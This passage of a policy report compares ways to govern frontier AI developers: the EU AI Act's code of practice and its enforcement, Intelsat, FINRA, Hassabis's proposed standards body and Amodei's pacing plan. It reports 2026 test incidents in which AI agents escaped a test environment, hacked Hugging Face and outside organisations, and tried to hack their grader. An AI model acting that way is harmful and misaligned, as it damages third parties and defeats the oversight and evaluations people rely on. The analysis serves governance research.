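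The ministry's announcement mentions no terms for withdrawing from WAICO, and if the agreement has none, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention would apply. In practice a state can stop taking part. The Soviet Union announced in 1949 that it was leaving the World Health Organization, whose constitution has no exit clause, and the organisation treated it as an inactive member until it returned in the 1950s. Withdrawal terms would matter more if WAICO began to make binding rules. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, thinks it could do so through binding principles and guidelines, without a new treaty.

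Easy entry can also mean that a member loses less by leaving. The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined less than four months later and left again in January 2026. If a developer could return to a common body just as easily, it could leave, train a model above the limit and come back with its lead intact. The body should readmit a developer only after inspecting the models it trained while outside, and should apply the limit to any that exceeded it.

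## The EU's code of practice for AI developers

The EU's AI Act binds developers directly if they put their models on the European market, wherever they are headquartered, whereas arms control treaties bind governments and WAICO has only governments as members. Most frontier developers are American, so the Act shows how companies respond to binding rules from a body that neither they nor their government belongs to.

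### From the treaties to the developers

The EU adopted the AI Act using the power over the common market that its member states had given it. Part of the Act covers providers of general-purpose models. These are companies that develop a model capable of many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and offer it in the EU. Their duties began on 2 August 2025 and are stricter for models that pose a systemic risk.

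| Duty | Which providers | Chapter of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model | All, except for most open-source models | Transparency |
| Have a policy for obeying EU copyright law | All | Copyright |
| Publish a summary of the training data | All | None, but the Commission supplies a template |
| Test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft | Those whose models pose a systemic risk | Safety and Security |

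Only the Commission can enforce these duties. It does so through the AI Office, a department it set up in January 2024, as Novelli and colleagues describe. Because the office is part of the Commission, the Court's limits on handing powers to outside agencies do not restrict it.

The Act gives little detail on how to meet the duties, so it provides for a code of practice that does. Independent experts drafted the code after hearing from companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as voluntary. Providers that sign the code can show that they comply with the Act by following the code.

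### What the safety chapter requires

The Safety and Security chapter matters most to frontier developers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory works through these steps:

1. It writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk, including at least one that none of its models has reached, and estimates when a model will pass the highest level reached so far.
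2. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework.
3. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the possible harms are, and gives independent evaluators free access.
4. It continues with development and release only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.
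5. It sends the AI Office a report on the model before release.
6. It reports serious incidents by fixed deadlines, such as two days if an incident disrupts critical infrastructure.

Each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office can question those criteria, but the code sets no common limit on risk, so two rivals with similar models can reach different conclusions and the less cautious one can release first. That may be tolerable for safety testing, but a limit on training would fail if each developer could set its own.

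### Who signed, and why

The first list of signatories had 26 companies on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's current list has 21 companies that signed the whole code. A few small firms have dropped off the list, but no frontier developer has.

| Developer | Chapters signed | Stated position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All three | The code promotes transparency, safety and accountability |
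| OpenAI | All three | Signing is part of bringing capable and secure models to Europeans |
| Google | All three | It would sign, but the rules could slow down AI in Europe |
| xAI | Safety and Security only | It supports safety rules, but the copyright rules go too far and other parts harm innovation |
| Meta | None | The code creates legal uncertainty and goes well beyond the Act |

Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral also signed all three chapters. No leading Chinese developer signed. Meta's objection was the strongest. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) quotes Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, predicting that the code would "throttle" frontier AI in Europe.

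Companies that signed the code could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Under the Act, the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Bertuzzi also reports that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that signing was voluntary, but a company that must obey the law anyway gives up little by signing.

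### What a company owes without signing

Meta has the same legal duties as Google. By refusing the code, it gave up only a ready-made way to prove it meets them. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the code and explain any gaps, and warns that it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. xAI must show compliance by other means on transparency and copyright but can rely on the code for safety.

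Refusing the code is therefore much less serious than a state's opt-out from an EU policy. Denmark's opt-outs released it from duties, whereas Meta still has the same duties after refusing the code and only has to provide different evidence that it meets them. The signatories lose nothing by Meta's refusal. To escape the duties, Meta would have to keep its models off the European market.

### Enforcement since August 2026

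During the first year, the Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

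The percentage gives the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $6 billion. A developer that expected to gain more than that by breaking a rule could treat the fine as a business cost. Removing its models from the market would be a much stronger penalty.

The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, did not delay enforcement against general-purpose models. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

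#### The first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission had questioned more than 30 companies by 1 September.

The most serious cases concern two incidents from the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission later asked for more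 detail, including how the two developers had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 6 December it had announced no fines or recalls under these rules.

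The investigations may fail because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's preamble also exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to its products and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exemption covers AI agents that speed up its own research.

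The code may go further than the Act, because signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life. But breaking that promise does not in itself break the law, so the Commission would still have to show that the company had violated the Act.

#### A small office that depends on disclosure

Of the AI Office's 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office relies heavily on what developers tell it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, as reported in 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet Yicai. An open letter that Uuk summarises asks the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about their computing use and test results.

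Some providers neglect their duty to publish a summary of their training data, although anyone can check whether they have done so. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL, a research group in Dublin, found 39 summaries in the first week of enforcement and estimated that another 20 were missing. In March, before the Commission could compel companies to cooperate, an AI Office official said that the large ones had been more hesitant than some smaller providers to share information, according to Bertuzzi's *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (2026).

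### Whether a developer would give up Europe

The law applies to a developer only as long as the developer wants to sell in the EU. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act, then a draft, and would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

Developers have often withheld individual products in Europe, but usually not for long. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the country's data protection authority objected, and restored it with new privacy controls. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU that July, two months after releasing it in 180 other countries and territories. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 2024, according to Euronews (2026). In each case the company adapted or waited rather than give up the market.

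Meta went further in 2024, when it refused to license its image-processing Llama 3.2 models to people and companies based in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. But Meta gave these models away, so it lost little direct revenue by withholding them. Its advertising business in Europe continued as before, which shows that a company can withhold one model from the European market while keeping the rest of its business there.

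The best evidence on how common this is comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the British research organisation GovAI. It covers 375 language models and finds that developers delayed or never released at least 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. Euronews reports 68 cases in total, 56 of them caused mainly by regulation, and says that Meta delayed or withheld 26% of its releases in the EU.

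*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) found that data protection law accounted for most of the regulatory delays, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. The British figure supports this, because the UK has similar data protection rules but no AI Act. In the first five months of 2026, developers did not delay or withhold any publicly released model. But GovAI's data end before the Commission could fine anyone, so they show how developers reacted to the Act's duties but not to its penalties.

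#### When leaving would pay

Compliance has so far required paperwork, testing and some delay. A training limit would cost a developer much more, because it would hold back the model the company sells everywhere. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year, 20 of it from the EU. If it leaves the EU market to avoid the limit, it keeps 80, so leaving is profitable if training beyond the limit increases its revenue elsewhere by more than a quarter. If countries that provide 60 of its revenue all enforced the same limit, the remaining 40 would have to grow by more than 150%. The EU's market may therefore be large enough for the EU to enforce a testing duty but too small for it to enforce a training limit alone.

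The threat's force also depends on whether the EU would carry it out. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could restrict or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But a recall would also hurt the European companies that use the model, and governments want the most capable systems for their own defence. In May the Commission was negotiating with OpenAI for access to a model that could find weaknesses in computer systems (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). A fine is easier to impose because it leaves the product available.

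The EU cannot always keep a model out either. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its chatbot in January 2025, Italy banned the app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argues that a ban on weights is very hard to enforce because copies spread across many sites and countries. Being shut out of the market hurts a developer that sells a service far more than one that gives its models away.

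The American government can also keep a model out of Europe before the EU has any reason to. GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its public Fable model and the restricted version of its Mythos model in 2026, and suggests that such controls may now limit European access more than regulation does. The EU can't use the threat of exclusion to influence a developer whose own government has already stopped it from selling in Europe.

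### Spreading abroad or keeping products away

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the worldwide spread of European rules the Brussels effect. A company that wants to sell in the EU often finds it cheaper to follow the EU's rules everywhere than to make two versions of its product, and other governments then copy the rules. The argument about companies fits frontier models fairly well. Training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive, so a developer that tests a model for the EU has usually tested the one it sells elsewhere. Its security measures also protect the same weights wherever its customers live. The argument fits content labels and privacy settings less well, because a company can easily change those by region.

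Chatham House expects the code to have a global impact, though it acknowledges strong disagreement about how far other countries will copy EU rules on AI. It points out that many companies complained about the code but signed it anyway. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI published an account in July 2026 of how its safety work follows the code. California passed a law in 2025 that, much like the code, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. This resemblance is weaker evidence of the code's influence than it seems, because several developers had written such frameworks before the code existed, and both the code and the Californian law may be based on them.

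The US government has kept to self-regulation instead of following the EU. In September 2026 it announced "morally binding" commitments, and Meta and xAI were among the signatories, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Meta may therefore have objected to the EU's rules in particular rather than to common commitments in general.

Critics think the rules will deprive Europe of products and investment. In July 2025 the heads of several large European companies asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. A 2024 report for the EU by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, listed the Act among the "onerous" barriers to innovation. GovAI's figures support the claim that regulation has delayed products, but critics so far have little evidence against this particular law. The delays came mainly from privacy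 rules and became rarer as companies learned what regulators expected.

### What a developers' body could copy

A developers' body could copy the combination of a compulsory duty and an optional code. Its founding law would make safety testing and incident reporting compulsory, but a developer could prove its compliance without following the code if it accepted closer inspection. The body should apply its duties from the start of training, not from the first sale, so that they cover tests and internal use. It would also need several large markets to enforce its decisions together. A developer that broke the training limit should lose approval for all its frontier models, so that it could not give up one product and keep selling the rest.

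## Two bodies with companies as members: Intelsat and FINRA

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer has duties but no vote on them. Two older organisations gave companies both duties and a vote. Intelsat, which ran the first global satellite network, had telecom operators as members alongside their governments. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates stockbrokers in the United States, and its members are the brokerage firms.

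### Intelsat's two agreements

Intelsat began in 1964 as a temporary arrangement between the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries. Its permanent rules, two linked agreements, took effect in February 1973. Only states could join the first, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), published in the United Nations Treaty Series. Each state either signed the second, the Operating Agreement, or designated a public or private telecom operator to sign it. The United States designated the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company that Congress had created in 1962. Under the treaty, each country's law determined how far its government could direct its operator.

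| Organ | Who sat on it | Votes | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | The states | One each | General policy, treaty amendments |
| Meeting of Signatories | The operators | One each | General rules on access and charges |
| Board of Governors | About 20 governors, for the larger operators and groups of smaller ones | Weighted by use | Building and running the network |

Each operator had to own a share of Intelsat equal to its share of the network's use. Intelsat measured use by the charges each operator had owed over the previous six months and recalculated the shares every March, with a minimum of 0.05%. If the network was worth $500 million and an operator's share of use fell from 10% to 8%, the operators whose shares had grown had to pay that operator $10 million for the difference. The share also determined how much new capital an operator contributed, so the heaviest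 users paid most of the cost.

Votes on the board followed use too, mainly for international traffic, but no governor could cast more than 40% of them. Any excess went in equal parts to the other governors. If the board could not agree unanimously, an important proposal could pass in either of two ways:

- At least four governors with two-thirds of the votes supported it.
- All but three of the governors supported it, whatever their share of the votes.

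The cap mattered most to the United States. Its share had started at 60.1% under the temporary arrangement and could not fall below 50.5%, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). With its share capped at 40%, the American governor could stop a proposal from passing the first way, because the others had only 60% between them. But on a board of 20, any 17 governors could pass it the second way, so the United States needed three allies to be sure of blocking it. In the EU, blocking a proposal similarly takes at least four states.

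The states could even amend the treaty by majority. An amendment had to be accepted either by two-thirds of the states, if they also held two-thirds of the investment shares, or by 85% of the states regardless of their shares. It then bound every state that had not left, including those that opposed it. The EU has always required all its members to ratify a treaty change. Easy exit probably made majority amendment more acceptable to Intelsat's members, as Weiler's argument about exit and voice would predict. States could not join in part, because the treaty allowed no reservations.

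### How a state or an operator left Intelsat

A state or an operator could leave Intelsat on three months' notice without giving a reason. When a state left, its operator left on the same day. An operator could leave only if its government passed on the notice, and passing it on counted as accepting the departure. The government then had to take the operator's place itself, designate another operator, or leave too. A country therefore could not stay in the organisation with nobody to pay its share after its operator left.

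A member that gave notice lost its votes at once and took on no new obligations. The operator still had to pay its share of any contracts Intelsat had already authorised, and Intelsat repaid the value of the operator's investment over time. The Republic of China (Taiwan) gave notice on 10 September 1976 and left exactly three months later. The People's Republic of China joined the following August. These terms divided the money fairly but would not work for a training limit, because a developer could stop complying on the day it gave notice, which a state leaving the EU cannot do.

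Intelsat could also remove members. If an operator was three months late with a capital payment, it automatically lost its rights but kept its obligations. After three more months, the other operators could vote to treat it as having withdrawn. The states had the same power over a state that broke the treaty.

The treaty put much weaker limits on members that built rival networks. A member planning its own satellites for international traffic had to consult the others first, partly to avoid "significant economic harm" to the common system. But the Assembly could only make a recommendation in response, and the treaty exempted satellites used solely for national security. European and Arab countries set up regional systems without leaving Intelsat.

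### Why the members privatised it

Forethought attributes the 2001 privatisation mainly to competition and the end of the Cold War. Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s and regional systems in the 1980s. In the 1990s, fibre-optic cables took over its telephone traffic between fixed points. Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries. Because it had to charge every user the same rate for the same service, prices also fell in poorer countries, where they would otherwise have been much higher. Rich countries were then paying for a system they no longer needed, and the United States had less reason to use satellites to win over poorer countries once its rivalry with the Soviet Union had ended.

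The United States also pushed privatisation through, with a 2000 law that required the American telecom regulator to restrict Intelsat's business in the country unless it privatised. In July 2001 the network passed to a private company, and the member states kept only a small organisation to check that the company continued to serve poorer countries.

In Kölliker's terms, Intelsat attracted members while it could withhold its main benefit from outsiders, and lost their support once they could buy the same service elsewhere. A developers' body that relied only on shared test data would face the same risk if developers found another source of good tests.

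### Forethought's proposal for an international AI project

In March 2025, the research organisation Forethought proposed Intelsat as a model for a joint international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental tasks. Earlier proposals were mostly modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or the physics laboratory CERN. Forethought argues that Intelsat is a closer match because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, as they did satellites.

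The proposal draws three main lessons from the early years:

- **Weighted votes with large majorities.** The United States kept control under the temporary arrangement, but 14 kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, the figure fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them for good.
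- **A small group and a temporary agreement first.** The founders signed two years after the American law that created Comsat, partly because they left the hardest questions for later. In return for early control, the United States promised to renegotiate.
- **A chance to steer the technology.** AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, was planning its own network, which would mainly have served rich countries. The US government preferred satellites in a higher orbit that stayed above the same spot, because they could reach poorer countries with cheaper ground stations.

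Forethought's summary of the permanent rules contains one error. It gives the operators weighted votes in their general meeting, but under the treaty each operator has one vote.

Forethought does not argue that a joint AGI project is desirable, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project, and it leaves membership, voting shares and enforcement for later work. It also lists important differences between satellites and AGI. The military uses of AGI matter more, so governments may refuse to share the technology. Private companies lead AGI development and own almost all the specialised chips, whereas governments did much of the early work on satellites and the US government controlled the rockets. The United States also depends more on its allies for AGI than it did for satellites, especially on Taiwan for making chips and on the Netherlands for the machines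 that make them.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* is a more concrete version and includes draft treaty text. Its author thinks most of the benefit would come from a project that had a monopoly on AGI development and made it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

That monopoly is the main difference from a developers' body. Intelsat's operators shared one network, and Comsat paid other companies to build the satellites. A project built like Intelsat would replace competing developers or make them its contractors, while a developers' body would let them keep competing but limit how fast they go. Intelsat is therefore useful evidence of how to give companies and governments separate roles, but offers little on how to hold competitors to a common limit.

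### Why US brokers have to join FINRA

A 1938 US law let brokers form associations to write and enforce rules for their own industry under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the largest of these associations merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It is a private non-profit corporation, funded mainly by the industry, and oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers.

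Until 1983 a broker could choose direct supervision by the SEC instead of joining the association. Congress then abolished that choice. A firm that trades securities with the public must now belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one open to ordinary brokers. A narrow exception covers firms that trade only on an exchange they belong to. Membership is formally a contract, but a firm that refuses to sign it cannot do business.

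FINRA must file its rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules, inspect its work, overturn its penalties and, as a last resort, withdraw its registration. FINRA's member firms elect some of its governors, with seats set aside for small, medium and large firms, but governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it.

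### How FINRA disciplines a firm

A typical case runs as follows:

1. FINRA's staff examine the firm, which must hand over documents and answer questions. A firm or broker that refuses can lose the right to work in the industry.
2. If the firm does not settle, the staff file a complaint. A hearing officer and usually two people from the industry decide it.
3. The firm can appeal to a council inside FINRA, which can reduce the penalty or increase it.
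4. The firm can then appeal to the SEC, and after that to a federal court.

FINRA's penalties range from a reprimand and a fine to suspension or expulsion. Exclusion is its strongest penalty. A firm has to pay its fines to stay in the business, but a federal appeals court held in 2011 that FINRA cannot sue to collect them, so somebody who leaves for good can leave a fine unpaid.

Expulsion is therefore a stronger threat to a broker than it would be to an EU state. Both would escape the common rules, but the broker would also have to give up its business.

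#### What resignation means

A firm may resign from FINRA whenever it likes, but it must then give up the business that requires membership, which is also the main consequence of expulsion. It cannot resign to avoid a penalty it expects. Under FINRA's by-laws, a resignation does not take effect while a complaint against the firm is pending. For two years after a firm leaves, FINRA can also bring a new case over what the firm did as a member.

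A broker can, however, switch to a neighbouring business that does not require FINRA membership. Investment advisers, who manage clients' money for a fee, answer to the SEC or to state regulators instead. Some brokers have made this switch, which, along with mergers, helps explain why FINRA has far fewer member firms than the roughly 5,000 it had in 2007. A frontier developer could try something similar by giving up sales and using its best model only internally, so the law would need to require membership to train frontier models.

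#### Constitutional challenges

American courts are wary of letting private companies make binding rules for their competitors. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with the miners, fix wages and hours for everyone else in the industry. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law, because the industry's boards now only proposed prices and a government agency decided on them. Courts have since used that distinction to uphold self-regulation by brokers. Like the Court of Justice in the Meroni case on scrap iron, they accept private help with public tasks as long as a public authority keeps control.

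Alpine Securities, a broker based in Utah, tested that control when FINRA tried to expel it through an accelerated procedure. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision. Otherwise a private body could put a company out of business before any government agency had looked at the case. But the court let FINRA's proceedings continue and did not settle Alpine's broader claim that FINRA's officials hold government power without a proper government appointment. In 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

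Under the ruling, an American AI body on this model would need quick government review, for the same reason that a developers' body needs a fast tribunal.

### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States set up a similar organisation for AI. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* describes a federally overseen Standards Body, with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI on its board. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need a lot of computing power and salaries high enough to attract the best researchers.

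The body would choose benchmarks and update them regularly. A model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were public. Weaker models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs of deception. At first the body would design them with the developers, but it would later write its own secret tests so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

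The duties would grow in stages:

1. Developers voluntarily share their models for review up to 30 days before release.
2. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the US market.
3. If the danger requires it, the body tightens the system further, which could include "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs".

Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes the first-stage review period as at least 30 days, but Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days", which would allow a developer to hand over its model the day before release.

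The slowdown is the least developed part of the plan. Hassabis does not explain who would order it, how the board would vote or what would happen to a developer that refused. Refusing approval for a finished model would not stop a company from training the next one. FINRA is only a partial precedent. A broker needs FINRA's approval before a major expansion, but FINRA decides firm by firm and has never told the whole industry to slow down. An agreement among rivals to slow down might also break antitrust law.

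#### What became of it

Competitors quickly praised the idea. Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent", according to Kahn and to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. But Amodei preferred a federal agency that had the power from the first day to block a release, and Altman preferred an international forum led by the United States.

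In June, President Donald Trump created a voluntary process for reviewing the national security risks of advanced models before release (Williams, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order*). The same month, the US government used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, and developers complained that they could not predict what it would do next. According to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The AI industry and Wall Street would both help set its standards. At the time of the report, the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it.

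Officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation. By late August the order had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In mid-September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Gadinis (2026), *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). That month the White House announced the "morally binding" commitments. Hassabis had told Axios that he wanted the body to be operating before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*), but that now looks very unlikely.

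An executive order could have started the voluntary stage but probably not the compulsory one. FINRA's power comes from an act of Congress, and the SEC's authority over self-regulatory organisations covers the securities industry. Congress would almost certainly have to pass a new law to make passing a private body's test a condition of releasing a model.

### Capture by the industry

An industry can capture its regulator by making it lenient towards existing members or by using it to keep out newcomers. FINRA's critics mostly accuse it of leniency. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who thinks some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. FINRA can also label a firm as high-risk. In the first year it gave no firm that label, but SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG advises law firms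 in securities disputes, so it isn't neutral, but it used public records of complaints and penalties that others can check.

Leniency could be a bigger danger in AI than in broking. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single broker's fees are vital to it, but if five developers funded a body equally, each would supply a fifth of its budget. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare the arrangement to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose ratings lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They also doubt that a majority of outsiders on the board is enough, because the outsiders' interests can change.

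Hassabis's answer, in the interview with Axios, is a board with an independent majority. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and also restrict what AI companies fund. The companies would pay for shared testing equipment but not for the work of defining what counts as safe, and research institutes and civil rights groups would run the evaluations. The companies would also commit their money and access to their models for several years in a single agreement, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. This protects the body better because it limits what a developer can threaten as well as who sits on the board. But other donors or taxpayers would have to fund the standards, and Hassabis's plan appealed to the Trump administration partly because taxpayers would not have to pay.

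The voluntary start is another weakness. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Fortune that he understood the practical argument for it but wanted a precise plan for making the rules mandatory, as well as independent audits. His demand is reasonable, because Hassabis's version would make the rules mandatory only after the tests prove "effective and robust", and nobody has defined when they will have met that standard.

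Axios points out that the largest developers already have the lawyers and security teams they need for certification, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models answers most of this objection, but it does not help a small company that reaches the frontier, which would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious competitor. The body could charge developers in proportion to their computing power, much as Intelsat's operators paid according to use, while giving each an equal vote.

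Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, is more worried about capture by the president. He argues that since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, the president can dismiss the head of any federal agency except the Federal Reserve. A body under the SEC or the Treasury would therefore answer to the White House. But the courts require a government agency to control any private body that exercises public power. Closer supervision by an agency would make an AI body safer from a constitutional challenge, but it would also give the president more influence over it.

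Gadinis would avoid the problem with an independent board that only writes standards, while private auditors check whether developers meet them. He models this on international accounting, where the profession set up a standards committee in 1973. In 2001, under pressure from the SEC, the committee became a board of full-time members who had given up their ties to accounting firms. But governments require companies by law to follow accounting standards. Gadinis's board could not hold an unwilling developer to a training limit unless a government also required developers to follow the board's standards.

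### Limited reach abroad

FINRA has authority only over brokers who do business in the United States, and Hassabis's body would have the same limit. A foreign developer would have to pass its tests only if it wanted to reach American customers. Kahn notes that the body could still have wide influence, because many countries' drug regulators rely heavily on the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration. But a government that built a powerful model for its own military would not need access to the American market, and an accident with that model could harm people everywhere.

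Other governments may also refuse to treat an American body as the authority. Nguyen and colleagues expect reluctance in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo, and suggest reserving seats for allied governments from the start. That might win over allies, but it offers China nothing. Another route could be international standards that each country adopts for itself, as in accounting. Gadinis counts more than 140 jurisdictions that now require the international accounting standards, although the United States never adopted them for its own companies. Common tests for AI could spread in the same way, though common limits on training probably could not.

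### Consent, votes and the cost of leaving

| | Intelsat, 1973–2001 | FINRA |
|---|---|---|
| Who consents | The state by treaty, then its operator by contract | Congress by law, and the firm by entering the business |
| Who votes | States and operators separately, with weighted votes on the board | Firms elect part of the board, and the SEC can overrule it |
| What leaving costs | A share of past commitments, less the repaid investment | The brokerage business, with liability for past conduct |

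Intelsat operated across borders because states agreed to it, but members lost little by leaving once they had other networks to use. FINRA can make leaving very damaging for a member, but only within one country. This difference comes more from the law behind each body than from its voting rules. If the United States had a FINRA-style law for AI developers, a developer that left the body would risk losing its largest market, a greater loss than giving up Europe.

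Intelsat's voting rule would also need adapting. It lets all but three members pass a proposal, so in a body of five developers, two could bind the other three. Requiring all but one to agree would keep the rule's useful feature, that the largest member cannot block a decision alone.

A developers' body could copy FINRA's link between membership and permission to do business, but each home state would need to write that link into its own law. To hold the states to it, the body could borrow a rule from Intelsat's treaty. If a developer left, its government would have to either take over the developer's obligations, by imposing the same limit on the company directly, or leave the body as well.

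## The developers' own attempts in 2026 and the antitrust obstacle

Since September 2026, the frontier developers have endorsed a plan for a slower pace and signed several joint pledges, but they have announced no common limit on training. One reason is competition law, which treats rivals who agree to hold back their products as a cartel.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face alarmed him because OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could hijack computers across the whole internet. His plan would let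 training continue at a slower pace, and he thinks even an extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the risk.

The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives an outside team, such as the evaluation group METR, the kind of access its employees have. The team checks whether the developer keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps assess both finished models and the training process. Some bank supervisors already work inside banks in this way.
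2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The only commitment so far is Anthropic's promise to admit the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic can withdraw that promise on its own unless governments make admitting evaluators compulsory for every frontier developer, as Amodei asks. The evaluators would provide the neutral verification that many "Pacing the Frontier" signatories wanted. But they can only check commitments that exist, and a limit on speed comes only in the second step, parts of which Amodei calls "legally challenging" without government support.

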